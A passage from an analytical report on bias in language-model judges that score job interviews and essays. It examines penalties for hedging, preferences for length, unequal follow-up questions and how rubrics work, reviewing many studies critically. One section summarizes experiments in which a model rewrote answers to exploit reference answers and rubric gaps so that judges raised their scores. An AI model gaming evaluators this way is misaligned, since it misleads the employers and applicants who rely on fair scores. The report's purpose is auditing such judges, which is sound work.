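0.666 × 1.8 / 60 = 0.02 points

on average. This is a very small disadvantage on a five-point scale. The studies may define hedges differently and the penalty may not be proportional, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to matter much. The people with most to lose are heavy hedgers of either gender.

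The average may hide larger differences in particular interviews. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes an experiment in which students wrote emails giving advice. Men became tentative about make-up and women about changing a tyre, especially when they thought they were writing to someone of the opposite sex. Women might therefore hedge more than usual in an interview for a job stereotyped as male, such as software engineering.

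Hedging can also affect an application before anyone scores it. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters to include features more common in women's language, such as hedges, tag questions and "we". Four older models wrote plainer, less formal text for these requests than for requests in the opposite style, while names had no consistent effect. An applicant who hedges when asking a chatbot for a cover letter might therefore get a less formal one, though the study changed several features at once and can't isolate the effect of hedging.

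### Self-promotion

Self-promotion goes further than confident phrasing because the speaker makes larger claims about their own ability. There is much less evidence on how judge models treat it. Some scoring schemes reward it openly. In *Invisible Filters*, one item in the self-promotion score was whether candidates "talk proudly about their experience or education", so modest candidates should lose points.

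Self-praise could also shift the judge's estimates in Stuart and colleagues' simulated interviews, though so could almost any other remark. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It tested whether models could infer seniority from real résumés and from synthetic ones, some with overstated experience. The models often picked up subtle signs that a simpler method based on word frequencies missed. But they only had to determine seniority, and a judge scoring teamwork may not detect exaggeration as well.

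None of these studies compares modest and boastful accounts of the same achievements, a comparison that is becoming more relevant as applicants prepare with chatbots. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people trying to persuade used hedging terms about 40 percent more often than language models did, so applicants who let a chatbot polish their answers may sound more certain than those who don't.

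### Attempts to remove the penalty

Kharchenko and colleagues tried three remedies, each in addition to the previous ones. They began with an instruction to give hedged and direct answers the same rating when they were equally strong. Next they asked the model to reason step by step and showed it examples of pairs that deserved equal scores. Finally, they fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, to treat the two versions alike. The table shows the gap that remained between confident and hedged answers, in points:

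| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Reasoning and examples added | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | not trained |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
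| Average | 0.666 | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.228 |

The instruction reduced the average gap by 11 percent, but the gap grew for OLMoE and Command R+. Adding reasoning and examples brought the reduction to 23 percent, though Gemma and the smaller Llama had larger gaps than with no remedy. Without OLMoE, the reduction would be 14 percent. An employer that only adds instructions to a prompt can't assume they will help without testing them on its own model.

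The paper reports that fine-tuning reduced the gap by 66 percent, but this figure compares five trained models with a baseline for all seven, because the researchers didn't have the computing resources to train Llama 3.3 70B or Command R+. For the same five models, the average gap fell from 0.551 to 0.228, or 59 percent. The gap hardly changed for OLMoE, which they had to train with reduced settings.

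A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, because a model that followed the examples in the prompt would ignore some hedges that are evidence of weaker knowledge. The examples presented "I know how to use Python and SQL" and "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL" as deserving the same score. They also equated a candidate who had learned of the company's expansion with one who believed they "saw something" about it.

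The fine-tuning has a more basic problem. Training adjusts a model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and here the loss was

loss = 0.5 × score difference + 0.5 × difference in rating probabilities + 0.2 × difference in internal activity + 0.1 × penalty for high scores

The first three terms of the loss compare the hedged and confident versions of an answer, and the last grows with the scores. No term rewards the model for scoring good answers above bad ones. A model that gave every answer a 1 would have almost the lowest possible loss and no hedging gap. The paper doesn't report whether the trained models still scored strong answers above weak ones, so the smaller hedging gap could partly reflect a reduced ability to tell them apart.

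## Length, detail and follow-up questions

Length is the hardest of the five features to audit because longer answers often deserve higher scores. An auditor can change a name or delete an article without altering the rest of the answer, but doubling an answer's length requires adding material. Whether a judge model should reward the longer answer depends on what was added.

Suppose an applicant, asked about teamwork, says they settled a dispute between two colleagues by drawing up a shared schedule. Describing a second dispute, at another job, would add evidence of the same skill. Explaining who objected to the schedule and how they won that person over would add detail about the same evidence. Saying that teamwork has always mattered to them and that communication is key would add filler. A word count doesn't distinguish between these additions. More evidence should normally raise the score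 and filler should not, but whether detail should is less clear. It makes a story easier to believe and shows what the applicant personally did, but a fluent talker can supply plenty of it about a minor achievement.

### Padding and truncating answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate length from content by padding some answers and truncating others. For the padding test, a language model answered 50 questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and creative writing. It then expanded each answer without adding any facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. For the truncation test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40 percent of its length. Between April and June 2025, five judge models compared the two versions of each answer and chose one or declared a tie.

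The truncation test means little by itself, because a model can pass it either by detecting missing content or by favoring longer texts. Adding padding distinguishes the two, since only a model that favors length would choose the padded version. Soumik's padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so 0 means no preference.

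| Judge model | Padding, minimal prompt | Padding, with step-by-step reasoning | Padding, with reasoning, rubric and both orders | Complete answer preferred to truncated one, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 24 of 25 |
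| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 25 of 25 |

With the minimal prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer answers even when the extra words added no facts. Soumik describes GPT-4o as neutral and Claude as preferring concise answers, but the evidence for Claude's preference is weak. Its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs. Chance could easily produce that difference unless nearly all the other pairs were ties. Claude's preference also reversed with the more elaborate prompts.

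The more worrying result for an employer is that the average padding score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 when the prompt asked for reasoning, and to 0.33 when it also asked for scores on a rubric. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, and a longer answer can look better on both. Careful prompting may therefore strengthen a preference for length, though 50 pairs are too few to be sure about any one model.

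The padding test also has two weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted preferences for whichever answer was longer, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was the original. The second weakness is that "elaboration without new facts" covers both detail and filler. A judge's preference for a fuller explanation over a 64-word one may be justified, and Soumik did not ask people which version of these answers they preferred.

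In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to deal with the last problem. They took pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated as equally good, turned them into synthetic speech, and asked models that process audio directly to choose between them. When one answer was at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer, every model they tested preferred the longer answer more often than the shorter one. An employer therefore can't assume that scoring recordings instead of transcripts removes the preference for length. But both experiments compared chatbot answers side by side, and neither shows how many points a long-winded applicant gains when a model scores one transcript at a time.

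### How length can predict scores without earning them

Checking only whether longer answers score higher can mislead an auditor who has no padded answers to test, as the Taiwanese exam study that Lin published in August 2026 shows. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set three times. They also graded a blank answer sheet, which got zero every time, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 0.990 of full marks.

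Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. Across model families, however, longer answers did not score consistently higher. Claude's answers were about 520 characters long and GPT's about 230, but their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. At high reasoning effort, GPT's answers were less than half as long as Claude's but scored 0.055 higher.

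An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a question is worth three points, and a judge gives one point for each correct item and ignores length. Three terse writers use 100 characters per item, and three wordy writers use 230.

| Writer | Correct items | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse A | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Terse B | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| Terse C | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| Wordy A | 1 | 230 | 1 |
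| Wordy B | 2 | 460 | 2 |
| Wordy C | 3 | 690 | 3 |

The wordy answers are 2.3 times as long as the others on average, but both groups average 2 points. Length and score still have a rank correlation of 0.72 across all six answers, because mentioning more items of evidence takes more room. Lin likewise explains that fuller answers to a question tend to be both longer and better, while a wordy style adds length without raising the score.

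That is probably right, but equal averages don't prove it. If GPT's answers were better than Claude's, a length bonus for Claude could have evened out the scores. No human marked the answers, so nobody knows whether the two families deserved the same score. Padding the GPT answers and grading them again would have been a more direct test.

The result is also hard to apply to an interview. Sixteen of the 24 questions had an official answer, and Lin's other experiments suggest that having one matters more than the written criteria. The essay questions are closer to open conversation, and the six writers' scores on them differed by at most 4% of full marks. This suggests that any length bonus was small, but the judges may just have been unable to tell the essays apart.

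### Length in essays marked by people

Human raters also give higher scores to longer essays, so a judge model could learn the habit from them. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared human raters with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, on three large collections of student essays. ASAP 2.0 contains persuasive essays by American schoolchildren, each with one overall score. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English, with separate scores for qualities such as grammar and organisation.

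The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, estimates what the model's correlation with length would be if its scores were related to length only through what they share with the human scores. The estimate is the human correlation with length multiplied by the correlation between human and model scores, which is about 0.6 for ASAP and 0.5 for the other two, based on the published agreement figures.

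| Essays | Length and human score | Length and model score | Expected from a noisy copy of the human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 | about 0.4 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 | about 0.2 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 | about 0.1 |

On ASAP, the model's scores correlated with length much less strongly than the human scores did. Kucia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept to the content criteria and avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. But the last column suggests that the gap comes from random disagreement with the human raters. Such disagreement weakens every correlation, including the one with length, so a model that copied the raters' habits imperfectly would have ended up at about the same figure.

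The learner essays suggest the opposite. On ELLIPSE, even perfect agreement with the human raters would have produced a correlation with length of only 0.18, so the model must have responded to something about longer essays that the raters weighed less. It could have been length itself, or a wider vocabulary or more developed argument, because learners who write more in the same time are often more proficient. Correlations can't separate these possibilities, and someone would have to pad or cut the essays to find out.

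### Telling the judge to ignore length

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) gave their judges the instruction "Do not consider conversation length as a factor". The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, read two interviews at a time and decided which was less likely to be AI-generated. The interviews resemble hiring more than exam answers do, but language models generated all of them, and the judges did not assess the candidates.

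With the instruction in place, longer interviews did slightly worse. Interviews with longer individual turns did better, and this effect was stronger. De Baer and colleagues conclude that the instruction countered the usual preference for long texts, at least for total length. But they didn't run the judges without it, so the judges may never have had that preference in this task.

The way the interviews were generated could also explain both effects. Half of them came from a single prompt that produced the whole dialogue, and half came from two models talking to each other. GPT-4o picked the two-model interviews in 71 percent of their comparisons and the single-prompt ones in 2 percent. The two methods also produced interviews of different lengths, and the analysis of length and rankings did not control for the method. Longer turns may therefore have been a by-product of the more convincing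 method rather than something the judges rewarded. Turn length is still worth checking in real interviews, because a judge could ignore the length of the whole transcript but favour people who give longer answers.

### Who gets a follow-up question

In an adaptive interview, the transcript's length depends partly on the interviewer. An applicant who gives a short answer may have more to say, and a follow-up question gives them the chance to say it. The judge model then scores the resulting transcript.

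Suppose two applicants have equally good examples of solving a problem. The talkative one brings up the example in response to 80 percent of relevant questions, and the terse one in response to 40 percent. If each question is an independent chance, the probability that the example comes up at least once in *k* questions is

1 − (1 − chance per question)^*k*

and the interviewer's policy makes a large difference:

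| Relevant questions asked | Talkative applicant | Terse applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Three each | 99% | 78% | 21 points |
| Three for the talkative applicant, one for the terse one | 99% | 40% | 59 points |
| One for the talkative applicant, three for the terse one | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

An interviewer that follows up on interesting answers will tend to produce the pattern in the third row, and one that probes thin answers will tend to produce the pattern in the fourth. The pattern in any row could occur even if the judge were perfectly fair.

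*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a system, used in a real course, that examines students in a typed conversation. A hidden evaluator model tracks the student's progress against a rubric and sends instructions to an interviewer model. After the first assignment, Challen and Zilles noticed that the evaluator was ending conversations once a student had met most of the criteria, so capable students who gave a satisfactory first answer never got the follow-up questions they needed to earn the top grade. They changed the rule so that the questions continued until the student had met every criterion or stopped improving. Although this changed only when to stop, it also gave some of their weaker simulated students the wrong grades, a problem they fixed before releasing the change.

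Follow-up questions can also give students too much help. Asking who takes part in the Turing test, for example, reveals that there are participants to name. The rubric therefore gives full credit only for points that students volunteer or supply after a general prompt such as "can you say more?", and partial credit for points that need a specific question. This is a sensible guard against leading questions, but it makes willingness to volunteer information part of the score. An employer might want that trait in a salesperson, but scoring it would underrate a programmer who knows the answer and waits to be asked.

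Challen and Zilles tested a simulated student, the "prompted knower", who knows everything but offers only one fact per question. This student should get "Satisfactory" at most under the rubric. The live system gave "Excellent" because the evaluator had included terms from the reference answer in its guidance to the interviewer, whose questions then supplied part of the answer. When a model graded the finished transcript instead, it gave "Needs Improvement", two grades lower. A terse but knowledgeable applicant could do very well or badly depending on how a system credits prompted answers. The deployment involved only 11 students and did not affect their course grades.

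### How unequal the follow-ups are

Several studies of research interviews measured how much the interviewer's behaviour changes what people say. The interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) read each person's first ten answers, then asked three to five adaptive follow-ups about anything unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or characteristic. The median exchange was 532 tokens long, compared with 368 for follow-ups that were the same for everyone. At that length, asking five follow-ups instead of three would add over 1,000 tokens to the transcript. Some of those would be the interviewer's words, because the adaptive questions quoted earlier answers.

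An AI interviewer's design affects how much relevant material it draws out, even when the underlying model is the same. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers, all built on GPT-5.4 mini, with 450 people. The one that drew out the most relevant material asked about every planned subtopic and probed wherever an answer lacked detail. Another tended to repeat itself when it didn't get enough information, and one participant complained that this was "the sixth time you've asked me the same question". Two employers could therefore buy interviewers based on the same model and hear very different amounts from the same applicant.

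AI interviewers may nevertheless treat talkative and quiet people more evenly than human interviewers do. In the typed interviews of *Can AI interview?* (2026), AI interviewers asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for human interviewers, and the length of people's answers varied less, perhaps because frequent questions give talkative people less chance to write long answers. But five of the 20 people with an AI interviewer skipped at least one question, while none of the 21 with a human did. In a job interview, a skipped question would leave the judge with no answer to score.

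A simple safeguard is to fix the number of questions. The exam system that Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) describe in *Explain Your Code* asks every student three questions about their own program and allows 16 minutes, or 19 for students entitled to extra time. The clock stops while the model prepares a question. The interviewer in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) asked each of 246 people 16 questions. Everyone gets the same number of chances, but not necessarily equally good ones, because both systems adapt their questions. The exam system adapts them to the student's previous answer, and the interviewer adapts them to the person's apparent expertise. If hesitant phrasing makes someone seem less expert, they could get questions that give them less opportunity to show what they know.

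*Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) addresses that risk more directly. Its system learns to choose each question from a fixed bank, based on the conversation so far. The stated aim is to keep a person's style of self-presentation from biasing the assessment of their skills. In principle, the system would ask a modest applicant the questions needed to bring out information that a boastful applicant would offer unprompted.

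None of these studies compares the follow-up questions asked of different groups, such as native and second-language speakers. The nearest result is from the survey experiment in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), where 88 people dropped out when an AI asked one kind of probing question, compared with 43 when it asked none. The researchers found no subgroup in which the effect was larger. That is mildly reassuring about whether probing drives some groups away more than others, but it doesn't show whether interviewers probe some groups more.

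An auditor could measure this with simulated applicants. Challen and Zilles gave their simulated students an invented subject, the "Korvath Procedure", because a model playing an ignorant student kept revealing real knowledge from its training. An auditor could likewise invent a career, give two simulated applicants the same facts about it, and make one of them terse, hesitant or a speaker of another dialect. After many interviews with each, the auditor would compare the number of follow-up questions, how specific they were and how many of the facts reached the transcript. The test would pair applicants instead of texts, so the conversations wouldn't need to match.

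The simulated applicants would have to behave like real ones, and so far they do so only partly. Across 12 measures, results from Ivey and colleagues' simulated interviews correlated with those from real people at 0.86 on average. But simulated participants who disliked a question tended to say so, which prompted the interviewer to move on. Real people more often reported their discomfort only after the interview.

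## Whether a written rubric stops proxies from counting

How well a rubric keeps the five features from affecting a score depends on what it contains. It can name the qualities that count, describe the levels of each, supply a reference answer for comparison, and tell the judge what to ignore. The best evidence that rubrics make scoring more reliable concerns reference answers, which interviews usually lack.

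### Taking a rubric apart

Lin removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the Taiwanese exam questions. Removing the criteria and levels made little difference, but also removing the official answer cut the ICC to 0.628 and inflated the scores. Even the sheet of official answers dropped to 0.957 of full marks when the judges had nothing to compare it with.

Removing the official answer from the rubric did less damage when a judge could work out the answer itself. On a mathematics question and one of the civics questions, the judges' scores were spread as widely as before. On questions that the judges could check only against the official answer, the spread shrank to about a third of its former size. Reasoning effort also began to matter. Without the official answer, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from the full-rubric scores by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

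Lin's main experiment also included six questions for which the exam boards had published no rubric, and on these the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark. The ICC was only 0.466, which looks like disagreement between judges, but they disagreed no more than on other questions. The ICC fell because they saw so little difference between the answers. The answers' average marks had a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with about 0.22 on questions with detailed rubrics. Suppose, for illustration, that different judges' marks for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.045 in both cases:

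detailed rubric: 0.22² / (0.22² + 0.045²) = 0.96

no published rubric: 0.043² / (0.043² + 0.045²) = 0.48

These figures are close to the ones Lin reports, although the judges are equally consistent in both lines.

The missing rubrics may not have caused the identical marks, because four of the six questions were essays, and three writing tasks among the 12 questions suggest that essays get similar marks anyway. The exam boards publish criteria for these tasks, with up to 26 levels, but no official answer, so these criteria are the closest match to an interview rubric. The six writers' essays got almost the same marks as each other whether or not the judges had the criteria, either because the essays were equally good or because the judges couldn't tell them apart.

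### What this implies for interviews

Lin didn't study interviews, names or dialects, so what follows is an inference. The judge can't work out the missing answer to a question such as "tell me about a conflict at work", because only the applicant knows what happened. If the exam findings also hold for interviews, criteria and levels alone will do little to help the judge tell strong answers from weak ones.

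When scores are closer together, a proxy that has the same effect on the score changes an applicant's rank more. Suppose hesitant phrasing lowers a score by 0.02, where full marks are 1. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, that is 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an applicant from the middle of the field to about the 46th percentile. If the standard deviation is 0.043, the same penalty is 0.47 standard deviations, and the applicant falls to about the 32nd percentile, even if all the judges agree on the scores.

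Some interview questions have right answers, so an employer can write down what a correct solution to a coding task must do or which facts a technical explanation must include. For open questions, an employer could write a reference answer instead, but that has its own risks. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six models score pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer was known to be better. Giving DeepSeek-V3 a reference answer raised its accuracy from 69.2 to 74.0 percent. The researchers then had another model rewrite the worse answer in each pair to exploit the reference. On these pairs, the reference lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 59.7 to 58.1 percent.

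The effect was larger in creative writing. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by at least half a point in 53 percent of cases for stories altered to follow the reference story more closely, compared with 8 percent for unaltered stories. Judges also favoured answers that shared superficial features with the reference, such as its structure and key words. A reference interview answer in polished, confident English might lead the judge to reward polish and confidence. A list of facts to look for, like the checks in the Brazilian exam question about ATP, gives the judge less style to match.

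### Naming what counts

A list of criteria helps only if the judge checks each one against the text. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* with 210 model-written résumés for 14 jobs in India. They started with résumés that met every requirement, then removed the evidence for up to three required qualifications or added up to three desirable ones. Four open-weight models marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear.

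All four judges reliably noticed the additions, but they noticed missing evidence at rates ranging from 26 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The weaker judges may have filled the gaps from a general impression, since someone with three years of backend programming probably knows SQL, the standard database language. If so, doing the same in an interview would favour applicants who sound like the judge's idea of a programmer.

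A judge with a rubric can have the opposite problem and give less weight to anything the rubric leaves out. Li and colleagues call this a criteria loophole, or criteria gap. They had a model rewrite texts to exploit such gaps and counted how often the score rose by a set amount. In creative writing, this happened more often for the rewrites than for unaltered texts with all five models tested. GPT-4o-mini's rate, for example, was 15 percent compared with 4 percent. In role-play dialogues, which the judges scored by deducting points for specific faults, the problem was negligible for the three ordinary models, but the two reasoning models' rates were about double those for unaltered texts (30 and 25 percent, compared with 15 and 13). Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the problem in role-play as negligible. Their measure would also count a rewrite that improved the text.

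A criteria gap isn't entirely bad for an employer. A judge that ignored everything outside the rubric would ignore dialect and names, along with any merit the employer forgot to list. But judges don't seem to ignore all unlisted features equally. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, every judge had a five-level rubric and still scored hedged answers lower.

Across the six models in the larger experiment by Li and colleagues, adding a rubric raised accuracy by about one percentage point on ordinary pairs and lowered it by about one point on pairs with a rewritten answer. A language model wrote those rubrics, which may partly explain these results. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a study in which simple model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult comparisons from 55.6 to 42.9 percent.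 It also cites evidence that model-written rubrics tend to emphasise surface features such as format and length. An employer who asks a chatbot to write the rubric could therefore get one that rewards a proxy.

### Halo

Even when a rubric splits a score into criteria, the halo effect lets a proxy for one criterion influence the others, because the judge's overall impression affects every mark. Suppose an applicant deserves 4 for problem-solving, 4 for teamwork and 2 for communication, but their halting speech gives the judge an overall impression of 2. If each mark falls halfway between the deserved mark and that impression, the applicant gets 3, 3 and 2. An employer who doesn't care about communication can ignore the last mark, but the other two still add up to 6 instead of 8.

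Li and colleagues call this criteria entanglement. In creative writing, altering texts to exploit it raised scores in 19 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 19 percent for unaltered texts. The effect was generally weaker in the role-play dialogues, where the judges scored each dimension independently.

The other criteria in a prompt can also change a verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts on chatbots' medical answers when a model checks one criterion at a time and when it checks up to ten together. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave an identical set of verdicts both ways for only 36 percent of the answers, although 89 percent of individual verdicts matched. The first figure is much lower because a single changed verdict makes the whole set different. With ten criteria, a one-in-nine chance of a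 change on each would leave only about 30 percent of sets identical. Random variation doesn't fully explain the changes, since repeating the same prompt gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time.

The evaluation software in *Autorubric* (2026) sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so one criterion's wording or score can't influence another. Separate requests can't remove a halo that comes from the transcript, because the judge reads the same halting answer in each one.

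Scoring each dimension separately may also lead judges to report faults that don't exist. When Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues containing 20 faults, judges that scored every dimension together never found more than about 15. Scoring one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. If judges are more likely to imagine faults in unfamiliar English, applicants who use it will be wrongly marked down more often. Autorubric lets the judge say it cannot assess a criterion, which would be useful when an applicant says little or the interviewer never asks the relevant question.

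### How much detail the levels need

Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score the 12,100 TOEFL essays that Gayed later used. Each prompt contained the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or just an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5. Yoshida measured agreement with human raters using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

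For Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, the full rubric improved agreement with the human raters by at most 0.01 over the summary, and both were better than no rubric. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with the raters as the rubric became more detailed, because its scores drifted upwards. Even the prompt without a rubric described the task as rating second-language writing for a high-stakes English exam, which may have given the judges much of the information in the rubric. All four models are old, and their agreement with the raters was only about 0.6, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 between experts.

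Kucia and colleagues made a similar comparison between prompts that only named the qualities and prompts that described every level. For a single overall score, all five models' scores agreed better with human raters' scores when the prompt included the descriptions. With several qualities to score, the names alone did better in seven of ten comparisons, the descriptions did better in two, and one was a tie. The researchers suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with one another.

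The results for individual qualities are more relevant to proxies. The table shows how far Llama 3.1 70B's average marks for essays by English learners differed from human marks, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Names only | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 |
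| Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |

The model scored grammar about a point lower than people did, and describing the score levels barely changed this. The descriptions made the model much harsher about cohesion, meaning how well the parts of a text connect. They also narrowed the differences between the scores for the six qualities. A halo effect would predict this, but a stricter reading of the descriptions could produce the same pattern. The model may have been harsh partly because the prompts didn't mention that the writers were learners.

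Kucia and colleagues recommend having people mark a small sample of essays, measuring the model's average error against those marks, and correcting for it. For these essays, a sample of five was usually enough to detect the error. The correction fixes the average mark, but it wouldn't remove a difference in error between groups. If the model marks second-language writers a point too low and native speakers half a point too low, adding three-quarters of a point to everyone's mark still leaves a half-point gap between the groups.

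*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests six judge models and reports that the order of a rubric's levels and the order of its criteria also affect scores. Reordering the rubric changed which text ranked first on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. An employer can treat applicants alike by using the same order for everyone, but a different order might have produced a different winner.

### Forbidding the judge to consider something

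The evidence on prohibitions is limited and discouraging. Telling judges to rate hedged and direct answers alike removed only about a tenth of the hedging penalty. *Invisible Filters* instructed the judge not to speculate about the candidate's background, yet the Indian transcripts still scored lower. The study didn't test the prompt without that instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

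Telling a judge not to guess where someone comes from may also have been the wrong prohibition, because the judge can obey it and still mark down the person's phrasing. "Do not deduct marks for missing articles" addresses the problem more directly, but the employer has to anticipate every such feature. In the experiments by Kondapally and colleagues, naming a dialect in the prompt sometimes widened the gap, so a prohibition is worth trying only if the employer tests its effect.

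### When the rubric contains the proxy

Maity and colleagues had the judge score practice interviews on six criteria, three of which were fluency, tone (how formal, respectful and professional the student's language was) and grammaticality. These criteria fitted the study's purpose, which was to assess the communication skills of second-language speakers, but they would suit interviews for a programming job much less well.

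Suppose an employer uses these criteria anyway and adds up the marks, for a maximum of 30. Two applicants each get 4 for coherence, relevance and conciseness. The first speaks polished standard English and gets 5 each for fluency, tone and grammaticality, for a total of 27. The second gets 3, 4 and 2 for those criteria, for a total of 21. The judge has followed the rubric perfectly, yet the applicants differ by six points, a fifth of the maximum.

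Human scorers have the same problem. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the marks that three students of Korean gave to six essays by school pupils and 24 by language models. The language models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and 8.19 of those points came from two criteria, spelling norms and a register suited to the genre. The pupils' essays scored higher on average for creative content and natural phrasing, although the three scorers agreed poorly on those qualities. The rubric gave half of its marks to expression, whereas the national framework it drew on gave less than a quarter. The sample is tiny, but it shows how much the result depends on the weights chosen for the rubric.

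An employer can often replace a criterion about form with one about content. If fluency is in the rubric because programmers have to explain problems to colleagues, the employer could score the explanation directly, with one point for each of these facts:

| Fact | The applicant gets the point if they say |
|---|---|
| Problem | what went wrong |
| Cause | what caused it, even if they are not certain |
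| Action | what they personally did about it |
| Result | what changed afterwards |

In an invented example, one applicant says, "Server crash every night, I think because log file fill the disk. I write small script that delete old log. After this, no crash." Another says, "I'm passionate about reliability, and I worked closely with my team to keep our systems running to the highest standard." The first answer earns all four points on the rubric and the second earns none, but a fluency criterion would rank the second higher.

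The new criterion has weaknesses too. It favours applicants who have learned to tell stories in this form, which interview coaches teach. It also leaves a criteria gap, because it doesn't assess whether deleting old logs was a sensible solution. The judge still has to decide whether a garbled sentence states a cause, so hesitant or ungrammatical English could affect the score. The employer could check for this with a paired test that presents the same four facts in smooth and halting English.

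If the job requires clear speech, clarity should have its own score, with levels that describe the effect on a listener. "A customer would have to ask for this to be repeated" is closer to what the employer needs than "contains grammatical errors", since many ungrammatical sentences are clear.

### Teachers, interviewers and rubrics

The best-known evidence that a rubric can reduce bias in people is a 2020 experiment by David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California. His Education Next article, *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, describes an online survey in which 1,549 American teachers read a short account of a weekend, supposedly by a second-grade boy. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in one and Connor in the other.

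The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no definition of the levels. About 35 percent of those who read the Connor version rated it at grade level or above, compared with 30 percent for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points before rounding. The teachers then rated the same writing with a four-level rubric for how well the writer recounts an event, and about 37 percent of each group chose one of the top two levels.

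The result is encouraging, but the two ratings differed in more than the presence of a rubric. The rating with the rubric always came second, had fewer levels and covered a narrower question. Asking for a "grade level" can prompt a judgment about the child, whereas the rubric's "recounts an event with some detail" describes the text. That difference may be why the rubric worked, and if so, a vague rubric might have had no effect.

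The experiment's estimates are also imprecise. With about 775 teachers per version, each gap has, by a rough calculation, a margin of error of nearly five points either way. The gap on the vague scale could be anywhere from about zero to nine points, and the gap with the rubric could still be almost five. Comparing each teacher's two ratings would give a more precise estimate of the rubric's effect.

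Industrial psychologists have long recommended structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a defined scale. These interviews generally predict job performance better than free-form ones. But they standardize both the questions and the scoring, so their success can't be credited to the rubric alone. An AI interviewer that improvises questions and scores the answers with a rubric standardizes only the scoring.

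### The missing experiment

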